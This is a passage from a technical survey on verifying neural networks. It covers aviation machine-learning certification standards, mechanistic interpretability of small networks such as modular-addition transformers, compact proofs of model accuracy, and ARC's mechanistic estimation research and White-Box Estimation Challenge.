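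Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain where conventional software certification fails for neural networks. Engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements because the weights have no human-readable meaning. Testing standards also require developers to show that their tests exercise all of the code, but a single input exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so one test can achieve full coverage while showing almost nothing about whether the network behaves correctly.

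A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a new standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard treats the trained model and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one unit in the system hierarchy, called a machine learning constituent. This unit has its own requirements, but the standard does not require a hierarchical description of the network inside it. The existing standards for software and hardware still apply below that level. The new standard also covers how developers collect data, train the model and check that it keeps its performance when moved to the aircraft's computer.

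The first edition will cover only levels C and D, the lower two of the four main assurance levels. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A supporting report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

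Meanwhile, in November 2025, the regulator EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is now moving towards requirements for particular domains. In June 2026 it published a draft of its third set of technical guidance and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present. For its first approvals, though, EASA will accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B.

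The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, the pilot makes the decision, and the function is at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the FAA worries the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished product. The FAA wants evidence about the deployed model, including how much its output changes when its input is disturbed, which verifiers can bound.

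Runtime monitors and formal analysis of networks are both listed in Europe as possible evidence, but neither is an established route to approval. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without prescribing tools or methods. It also finds little guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the learned part. In the runway example, this step turned "stay within 6 metres of the centreline" into "estimate the position to within 2 metres", which was possible only because an equation described the plant.

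## Small networks reverse-engineered into known algorithms

Researchers have worked out almost completely how a handful of small networks compute their outputs. They found that the networks use algorithms that can be written in ordinary mathematics. None of the proofs about control systems depended on this kind of understanding. The best-studied of these small networks adds whole numbers.

### Addition on a circle

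Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network has about 226,000 weights, and nothing in its design relates to arithmetic. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorised these but did badly on the rest until, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get those right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

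The trained network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. A full turn corresponds to 113, so the subtraction takes care of itself. The network uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The calculation has three steps:

1. The first weights turn $a$ and $b$ into a cosine and a sine for each frequency.
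2. The attention layer and the neurons multiply these values and combine them using two identities from school trigonometry, in which $\alpha$ stands for the angle of $a$ and $\beta$ for the angle of $b$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

3. The last weights give each candidate answer $c$ a score, which is the sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies. The highest score wins.

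For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2. With $k = 1$, the number 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and 6 has cosine 0.623 and sine −0.782. The identities give a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of 0.975 for the sum, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The table shows the scores with one frequency and with two.

| Candidate | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
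| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The waves peak together only at the correct answer, so adding a second frequency widens the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.6. Modulo 113, a single frequency would score the nearest wrong answers at 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The trained network uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

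Nanda and colleagues tested this account against the weights. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, describe the map from the 512 neurons to the scores with less than 0.55 per cent error. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the neurons compute $44.6\cos\cos - 43.6\sin\sin$, whereas the coefficients in the identity are equal. 433 of the neurons closely follow a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

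They also ablated, or deleted, parts of the network and measured the effect on the loss, which is zero for a network that gives the right answer with certainty and 4.73 for one that guesses uniformly. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing. Keeping only those directions reduced it to half the intact network's loss. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy.

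The description also helped to explain grokking. The circular mechanism began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, some 8,000 passes before performance on unseen sums jumped, so test results alone would not have revealed it. But the researchers tracked the mechanism using the frequencies of the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

This description does well on three of the four tests from the first section. It is tiny, its steps combine, and its last step is the definition of modular addition. It falls short on the error bound, because the formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the scores, which is an average. With five equal frequencies, the correct answer leads by 2.4, so the network would be right everywhere if its scores, on the same scale, never strayed more than 1.2 from the formula. Here one can simply run all 12,769 sums, but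 larger networks need a bound. ("Bounds and estimates computed from an explanation of the network" covers proofs built on analyses like this one.)

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that similar networks can add in a different way. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. The standard one used the method above, which they call the Clock. The other had its attention weights fixed to give both numbers equal weight. It also placed numbers on circles, but then took the point halfway between the two inputs.

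The midpoint of two points on a circle lies on the line through the centre at the average of their angles. Doubling that angle gives the sum. Doubling normally takes a multiplication, but $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is never more than 0.17 away from $\cos 2t$, and two ReLUs make an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the midpoints lie inside the circle, in slices that correspond to the answers. Its score for candidate $c$ is approximately

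$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor makes the Pizza unreliable when the inputs are nearly opposite each other. In the example modulo 7 with $k=1$, both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 equal 2, but the correct answer scores 1 for 1 + 1 and only 0.22 for 3 + 6. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the Pizza cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 with one circle. Using several circles helps because each is unreliable for different inputs. With one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three left, it got 91.4 per cent right, while the Clock network still got every sum right.

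When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the second network, the Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in its scores. The Clock formula, which describes the wrong algorithm, still explained 75 per cent. So a fairly good average fit is weak evidence that a description is right.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with different mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher share. But of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent arranged their numbers in clean circles. With two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the other networks used lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for future study.

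A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This theorem identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number below 35 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. The networks cannot use exact remainders because the modulus, 59, is prime. Instead, a group of neurons with frequency 15, for example, responds to numbers spaced 59/15 ≈ 3.9 apart, and the network combines several such groups.

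Both papers can be right in a hierarchical description, because the networks may match at a coarse level and differ in how their neurons carry out the steps. But the coarse level is not always enough for safety, since it leaves out that the Pizza algorithm is weakest on nearly opposite inputs.

### Knowing which mathematics to try

Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves, made the addition network readable. Applied to networks that multiply modulo a prime, it gave a dense jumble of frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the choice of waves. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition when each number is replaced by its logarithm. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 4 has logarithm 4 and 5 has logarithm 5. These logarithms add up to 9, which is equivalent to 3 because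 the powers repeat every six steps. The third power is 6, which is also the remainder when 4 times 5 is divided by 7.

When a transformer trained on products modulo 113 was analyzed using waves suited to multiplication, its representation of the inputs was sparse and its neurons fell into groups by frequency. Finding this short description of the network took some number theory. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the addition work to other group operations, also notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition.

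### Programs extracted automatically

Nanda and colleagues did much of their analysis by hand. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that turns a trained network into a Python program without human help. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state after each. MIPS searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing what it computes. Next it looks for clusters or a regular grid among the hidden states, labels the states with bits or whole numbers, and searches for short formulas that reproduce the resulting tables.

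For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current answer digit and the carry. The extracted program sets the new carry to 1 when the two input bits and the old carry include at least two 1s, as in the method children learn for decimal numbers. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a program verifier, to prove that this program adds binary numbers of any length.

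The proof is about the program, and only tests connect the program to the network. To prove that the network matches the program, a verifier could try to show that from any state near one of the four clusters, each of the four possible pairs of input bits leads to a state near the correct next cluster. That would be 16 small contracts, and step-by-step reasoning like that for the feedback loop in the first section would extend them to inputs of any length.

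MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 Turbo failed to solve from examples. It often failed on tasks similar to ones it solved. For example, it extracted addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, and addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7. Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, noise and nonlinearity blurred the grid of hidden states, so the tables contained a few wrong entries and no simple formula fitted them. Other networks, such as those that find the most common number in a list, stored information in continuous quantities that MIPS could not convert to whole numbers. The 62 tasks exclude any that the networks did not learn perfectly.

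Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose basic operations mirror those of a transformer. Their method first translates the network into a RASP program that is exactly equivalent if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation. It then removes as much of the program as it can without changing the answers much.

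In one task, a four-layer network had to find the most frequent character in a string. Its exact translation into a program had 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three. In essence, the short program gives every character equal attention, which produces a table of frequencies, and outputs the most frequent character. For "banana", the frequencies are 1/2 for "a", 1/3 for "n" and 1/6 for "b", so the output is "a".

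Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. At least one network coped with the longer inputs on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks and 14 of the 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by grammatical rules). The method found programs for all eight of those tasks and nine of those languages. It found none for the three tasks and three languages on which no network coped. Layer normalisation caused some of the failures. For instance, the method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep, but not up to 3, where the linear replacement for layer normalisation failed.

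Success here means that the program gives the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of random test inputs. A program can therefore miss one input in ten and still count. The 16-million-line program has no such gap but is useless to a reader, so on this network the tests for accuracy and size pull in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, though it might contain simple programs for particular tasks. ("Features and circuits observed in large language models" looks at the evidence.)

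### Signal filters in a turbulence model

The networks above learned tasks with exact answers. *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling* (Subel, Guan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network trained for a practical task. Simulations of the atmosphere and oceans save computing time by using a coarse grid, which misses eddies smaller than a grid cell. The network estimates how these eddies affect the larger flow. It has 11 convolutional layers, which slide small tables of weights called kernels across the grid. Each hidden layer after the first has 4,096 kernels of 5 by 5 weights.

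The weights are hard to interpret directly, but the Fourier transform of each kernel shows which sizes of pattern it lets through. A low-pass filter keeps broad patterns and weakens fine ones. For example, averaging three neighbouring values leaves a row of 2s unchanged but shrinks an alternating pattern of 1 and −1 to a third of its size. High-pass filters do the reverse, band-pass filters keep a middle range, and Gabor filters pick out waves of a certain size and direction. Subel and colleagues found that the learned kernels were combinations of these standard filters.

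They used this to explain what happens when engineers adapt the network to a new flow by retraining one layer on a tenth as much data. Retraining the second layer worked best in all three test cases, although the usual advice is to retrain layers near the output. It turned a few nearly inactive kernels into low-pass filters, which the network needed because the large-scale patterns had changed. Retraining the tenth layer did not produce such filters.

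Popular Science's *Engineers finally peeked inside a deep neural network* reported that the network was, in essence, combining filters many scientists would use. This describes the kernels fairly, but not the whole network. If the layers contained only filters, they would combine into one filter, and multiplying their Fourier transforms would give its effect. But the ReLUs between layers create new frequencies. A ReLU applied to a pure wave outputs a constant, the original wave and a series of higher-frequency waves, so a list of filters does not determine what the network computes.

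In the study's preprint, *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure* (2022), Subel, Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it is still challenging to understand the physics learned by the entire network. A follow-up on ocean turbulence, *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (2025), again found low-pass, Gabor and high-pass filters and concluded that more is needed to explain how the kernels process information.

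### Proofs of principle or selected exceptions

The near-complete descriptions share three features. The networks have few possible inputs or a small alphabet, the tasks have exact answers, and researchers could use existing mathematics for the task. The turbulence network lacks the first two, and its description is the least complete.

The argument for treating these results as proofs of principle is that little pushed the networks towards readable solutions. Gradient descent rewards correct answers, which a great many settings of the weights would have produced, yet it arrived at trigonometric identities, a carry bit and frequency tables. Researchers also found the unexpected Pizza algorithm, which nobody had described before it turned up in a network. A network can also look unreadable merely because researchers have analysed it with the wrong mathematics, as the multiplication result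 shows. On this view, large networks could have short descriptions that nobody yet knows how to look for.

Selection may have helped at every stage. Michaud and colleagues dropped the tasks their networks could not learn, and Huang and colleagues kept, for each task, the network that performed best on long inputs. Even for modular addition, about two thirds of the one-layer networks in Zhong and colleagues' experiments did not form the clean circles that both known algorithms use. More fundamentally, the definition of modular addition fits on one line, so it is not very surprising that a network that computes it perfectly can have a short description. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful request or a good summary, and a network that recognises such requests or writes such summaries may have no description much shorter than its weights.

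The evidence clearly supports the first view's claim that training can produce networks with short descriptions. It gives much less information about how often this happens outside arithmetic and simple string problems. Huang and colleagues' results also raise a problem for safety. Their method worked mostly on networks that had learned a general rule and failed on all those that broke down on longer inputs, but engineers most need to understand the networks that are likely to fail in new conditions.

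## Bounds and estimates computed from an explanation of the network

The trigonometric account of the addition network fitted well on average, but that is not a guarantee. Researchers can also judge an explanation by what they can calculate from it, such as a proven minimum accuracy, and by how much computation that takes. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks small enough for them to compare every bound with the true value.

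### Proofs that use the mechanism

The networks are 151 one-layer transformers, each trained from a different random start to output the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head and no ReLUs. On average, they are right on 99.92 per cent of sequences.

There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible sequences, so running a network on all of them gives its exact accuracy. This takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

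In these networks, the attention a number receives grows about 3.4-fold each time the number goes up by one, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The attention head then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Each proof has two parts. The researchers first prove by hand, once for all possible weights, that a certain program never outputs more than a network's true accuracy. They then run the program on a particular network. The record of this run makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so they measure length by counting the program's operations. Their understanding of the network's mechanism only guides the design of the program. If that understanding is wrong, the bound is still valid but will probably be low.

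Their first shortcut rests on a property of attention. Ignore the order of the numbers, and fix the largest number, the last number and one wrong answer. Call the two remaining numbers $p$ and $q$. Attention divides every contribution by the same positive total, so the wrong answer loses exactly when

$$\text{base} + e(p) + e(q) < 0,$$

where $e(p)$ depends on $p$ but not on $q$. Suppose the network is right when both remaining numbers are $p$ and also when both are $q$. Then $\text{base} + 2e(p)$ and $\text{base} + 2e(q)$ are both negative, and so is their average, which is the expression above. The mixed case needs no check of its own. This cuts the number of cases from about $64^4$ to about $64^3$. Gross and colleagues deal with order by assuming the worst one in each case.

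Shorter proofs also avoid checking every triple, for example by treating each sufficiently small number as if it were the most harmful of them. The table gives average results for five of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Treat small numbers as a group | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
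| The same, without the averaging trick below | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Group small numbers and approximate more of the weights | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second for this model, but that factor grows with the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{14}$ triples and only 2.5 billion pairs.

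The averaging trick shows how understanding a network can tighten a bound with little extra computation. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that share a variable $y$. When $y = 1$, the first term is 0 and the second is within 1 of 10. When $y = 2$, the first term is 10 and the second is within 1 of 0. The sum is therefore never below 9. A program that minimises the terms separately gets 0 − 1 = −1, because it uses $y = 1$ in the first term and $y = 2$ in the second. If it first moves the second term's average for each value of $y$ into the first term, the first term is always 10, the remainder is at least −1, and the bound is 9. The trick works because the second term depends mainly on $y$, the kind of fact that reverse engineering uncovers.

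The bounds also depend on how accurate the explanation is. Some of the proofs replace the table of attention scores with a simpler one in which only the size of the attended number matters. Among proofs of the same length, networks whose tables were closer to this form tended to get better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general method for grading explanations, because an accurate and simple explanation gives a tight bound from a short proof. It cites two later works that use the method, by Wu and others (2024) on networks that learn group operations, which include modular addition, and by Jaburi and others (2025).

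An accuracy bound of 95.3 per cent still allows the network to get up to 790,000 sequences wrong, whereas the average network gets about 13,000 wrong. To rule out every failure, the bound would have to exceed $1 - 1/64^4$, or 99.999994 per cent. Compact proofs cover all possible inputs but allow some failures, while the image verifiers described earlier rule out every failure but only within a small region around one picture.

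### Small errors that a proof must add up

The proofs give looser bounds wherever the explanation leaves something out. To compute attention scores, the network multiplies several tables of weights together. Gross and colleagues found that each table was close to a very simple one, with a small remainder that had no pattern they could identify. These remainders largely cancel in the actual network, but a proof cannot assume this and has to allow for the worst way they could combine. When the researchers simplified each table separately, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the error itself, which made the resulting accuracy bound worthless.

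The gap between the worst case and the typical case can grow quickly with each layer. If 10,000 leftover terms of size 0.001 all have the same sign, they add up to 10. If their signs are random, the total is usually around 0.1, which is 100 times smaller. A second layer that adds up 10,000 such totals widens the gap to a factor of 10,000, and a third widens it to a million.

Multiplying the tables out exactly would avoid the problem but make the proof longer. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why noise fails to build up across layers. If so, even a very good explanation of a deep network would not lead to a short and useful proof. Their networks had one layer, no layer normalisation and a task with an exact answer, so this obstacle appeared in about the easiest setting possible. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about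 what typically happens.

### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the work on compact proofs, has built its research programme on heuristic arguments of this kind. They rest on a presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until there is evidence of a connection in the network's structure, and then correcting the estimate. For the 10,000 leftover terms, the presumption gives a typical total of 0.1. A heuristic argument may need revising if someone later finds a connection that changes the answer.

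ARC's main reason for wanting such estimates is that testing works badly for rare failures. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. In a million random tests, the expected number of failures is one, and there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. If the true probability is $p$ and we run $N$ tests, the typical relative error of the estimate is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}},$$

so to estimate a probability of $10^{-6}$ to within 10 per cent we need $N = 10^8$ tests.

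Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a case where knowing a model's structure makes it easier to estimate the probability of a rare event. A program that detects catastrophic outputs raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each holds with probability $10^{-6}$, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, so the probability of an alarm is their product, $10^{-18}$. Estimating this by sampling whole runs would take around $10^{18}$ runs, but about three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

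The estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If they all have the same cause, the true probability could be as high as $10^{-6}$, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC calls an estimate of a network's average behaviour mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure rather than generalised from observed runs. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but it gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with $n$ input bits suggests an average output of 0, but the network then outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs checked. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic method would estimate it as $100/2^n$, because the analysis gives no reason to expect the remaining inputs to behave like those hundred.

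In this programme, an algorithm uses the explanation to compute the estimate, so people don't need to be able to read it. The Alignment Research Center expects the structure of real networks to be too complex for people to understand fully, and allows an explanation to be as large and as opaque as the network. Such an explanation could still have parts that combine, but it would fail the test of being much smaller than the network.

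### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, sets a standard for these estimators. For any network design, there should be a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as random sampling with about the same computing time, provided it receives a suitable explanation. Let $M(x)$ be the network's output and $G$ the estimate. With time for about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, the estimator should achieve

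$$\big(G - \mathbb{E}[M(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)],$$

which is the squared error one would expect from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. The explanation may be no longer than a constant times the number of weights.

As it stands, this is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could just include the average. The full version therefore gives the network a second input, a context, and requires the average output for a randomly chosen context. There are too many contexts for the explanation to include the average for each one.

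The case for the principle is that any deviation from what independence predicts must have a source. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might be expected to output 1 half the time but do so only 49 per cent of the time. Detecting this by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the deviation arises because several gates reuse the same inputs, an explanation can include that fact. Alternatively, the circuit may depend only on its first ten bits and happen to output 1 in slightly fewer than half of the 1,024 possible cases. No further explanation exists for that, but the estimator can check all 1,024 cases in less time than it takes to run 10,000 samples.

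An explanation that nobody can find would be of little use. ARC therefore also proposes a stronger version, in which a second program monitors the network's training and builds the explanation during it, using compute proportional to that of training. ARC would accept even a doubling of the total compute.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call a broad form of the conjecture bold. This form would imply, for instance, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play a game.

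ARC had also hoped that some mechanistic estimator would always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that this holds for several problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula, but that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The original principle, which only requires the estimator to match sampling, remains open.

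### Passing cumulants from layer to layer

Wu and colleagues tested the approach on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the plain stacks of layers from the first section) with random weights. Their algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), without running the network on any input.

The algorithm instead keeps a summary of how the activations in each layer are distributed, in the form of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages. Second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, which record how far the activations spread and which of them rise and fall together. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and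 repeats two steps:

1. When a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, the algorithm calculates the new cumulants from the old ones by an exact rule.
2. When the layer applies a ReLU, the algorithm approximates the ReLU with polynomials suited to the Gaussian distribution and updates the cumulants, ignoring those above a chosen order $K$.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $d = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Each ReLU has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so $d$ has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If $d$ were Gaussian, the mean of $\mathrm{ReLU}(d)$ would be 0.329. The true value is 0.282, because $d$ is far from Gaussian and equals exactly zero a quarter of the time. The third cumulant of $d$ is zero by symmetry. Including the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.313, which is still 11 per cent too high.

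The Gaussian estimate is much better in a wide layer, because a sum of many independent terms is nearly Gaussian. If $d$ adds 128 ReLUs and subtracts another 128, all with independent inputs, the error is only about 0.04 per cent. Wu and colleagues show that the method's mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, they prove that it needs about $1/n$ as much computation as sampling. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLUs, though they expect to extend it to them.

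A higher $K$ makes the summary more accurate but much larger. At width 256, there are 65,536 covariances and 16.8 million third-order cumulants. The best version of the algorithm stores these in a factorised form, which cuts running time by a further factor of about $n$.

The experiments used ReLU networks of width up to 256, and the researchers took the average of $2^{34}$ random runs, about 17 billion, as the true value. With two hidden layers, the method's mean squared error was around 1,000 times lower than that of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the method did worse than sampling at $K = 4$. The comparison counts operations rather than running time, and in the current implementation, steps that account for few of the operations take up most of the running time.

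The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron's value exceeds 3 in networks with four hidden layers, using about as much computing as 5,695 random runs. The relative error of their estimates was under 30 per cent even for probabilities near two in a million. By the formula above, sampling would need about six million runs to match that accuracy.

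All of these networks were untrained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees no longer hold once training changes the weights. The AIcrowd page for a contest on the same problem describes random networks as the "base case" and trained ones as the ultimate goal.

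A trained network can have structure that appears only in the cumulants the algorithm ignores. Suppose ten neurons hold independent random signs, +1 or −1, and an eleventh holds their product. Any ten of these eleven values are independent, so no joint cumulant of up to ten different neurons reveals the connection. An algorithm that tracks cumulants up to order four would treat the eleventh neuron as random, although the other ten determine it. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part, and expect that finding the structured part will require a record of the training.

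### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The random networks gave ARC a problem with a clear score, and in May 2026 it opened a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and, within a fixed computing budget, estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it entirely.

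In Phase 1, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. When that announcement appeared, the organisers were still re-running the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks to decide the prizes, so the public scores are provisional.

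One of those methods, described in the participant report *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), replaced random inputs with a fixed set spread evenly in all directions, so that no region was over-represented by chance. It scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on the 50 public networks, partly because it used less than the full budget.

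*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's unofficial survey of the published methods, describes a new mechanistic estimator from an entrant called Team Puffi. The estimator keeps a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants. Its error in the last layer was 77 per cent lower than that of the third-order method of Wu and colleagues, but almost eight times that of sampling with evenly spread inputs on the same networks. The team did better by combining the two approaches, using cumulant estimates of the activations up to the ninth layer to correct the sampled averages. This lowered the squared error by 17.6 per cent.

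These reports are a selective sample. The post *A technique census of Phase 1* notes that one entrant counted 864 submissions that scored better than its own, nearly all of them undocumented. The organisers also removed two entries whose scores were far better than any published method could explain.

For Phase 2, which has a deadline of 17 October 2026, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error grows with the ratio of depth to width. This ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1 and is 1/64 in Phase 2, the same as in the four-layer networks on which their method beat sampling. AIcrowd nevertheless expects 16 layers to be difficult. One Phase 2 report, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), describes an entry that averages a covariance-based estimate (weight 3/4) with a sampling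 estimate (weight 1/4).

The Phase 1 results count against ARC's expectation, at least for deep, narrow networks and the methods people found in six weeks. They do not refute the matching sampling principle, which is about the best possible estimator. But random networks are supposed to be the easy case, and the networks people use are deep and trained.

### Where a proof or an estimate is enough

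A proof is useful in a safety argument because nobody has to trust the explanation behind it. A mistaken explanation gives a weak but still valid bound when used in a compact proof, whereas in a mechanistic estimate it can give a wrong number without warning. ARC does not require its estimators to check the explanations they receive, and says that checking them would probably take too much computation to be practical. Anyone relying on the estimate must therefore also trust the program that produced the explanation.

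Existing guarantees for estimates bound the average error over networks. If the mean squared error over random weights is $\varepsilon^2$, at most one network in a hundred can be off by more than $10\varepsilon$, but the guarantee does not identify which ones. It also does not cover weights that training or an attacker has selected.

Proofs also combine more safely. If proofs show that two components each fail on at most 1 per cent of inputs, then one or both fail on at most 2 per cent of inputs, however the failures are related. An engineer who multiplies the two numbers to claim that both fail on only 0.01 per cent of inputs has to assume that the failures are independent, and a shared cause could make the true figure 1 per cent.

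An estimate can be useful even where no useful bound can be proved. If leftover errors reduce the best provable accuracy of two networks to zero, an engineer can't use the proofs to choose between them, but an estimate may show that one fails a thousand times as often as the other. Estimates can also help when a network has a small but nonzero chance of failure. No sound verifier can prove that such a network never fails, and a general upper bound may be far too loose to show that the chance is acceptably small.

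ARC also wants to use estimates in training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training creates it, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and adjust the model to lower the estimate. The model could then learn to avoid a failure that had never occurred in any test. But training can also lower the estimate without making failures rarer, by finding weights for which the estimate is too low. A sound bound does not have this weakness, because when training raises a model's proven minimum accuracy, the model's true accuracy is still at least that high.

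Engineers can check an estimator against sampling only where failures are common enough to observe. Confirming a claimed probability of $10^{-12}$ to within 10 per cent would take about $10^{14}$ runs. For the rarest failures, confidence in the estimate has to come from the theory behind the estimator, and no such theory yet covers trained deep networks.

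## Measurements of modular structure in ordinary trained networks

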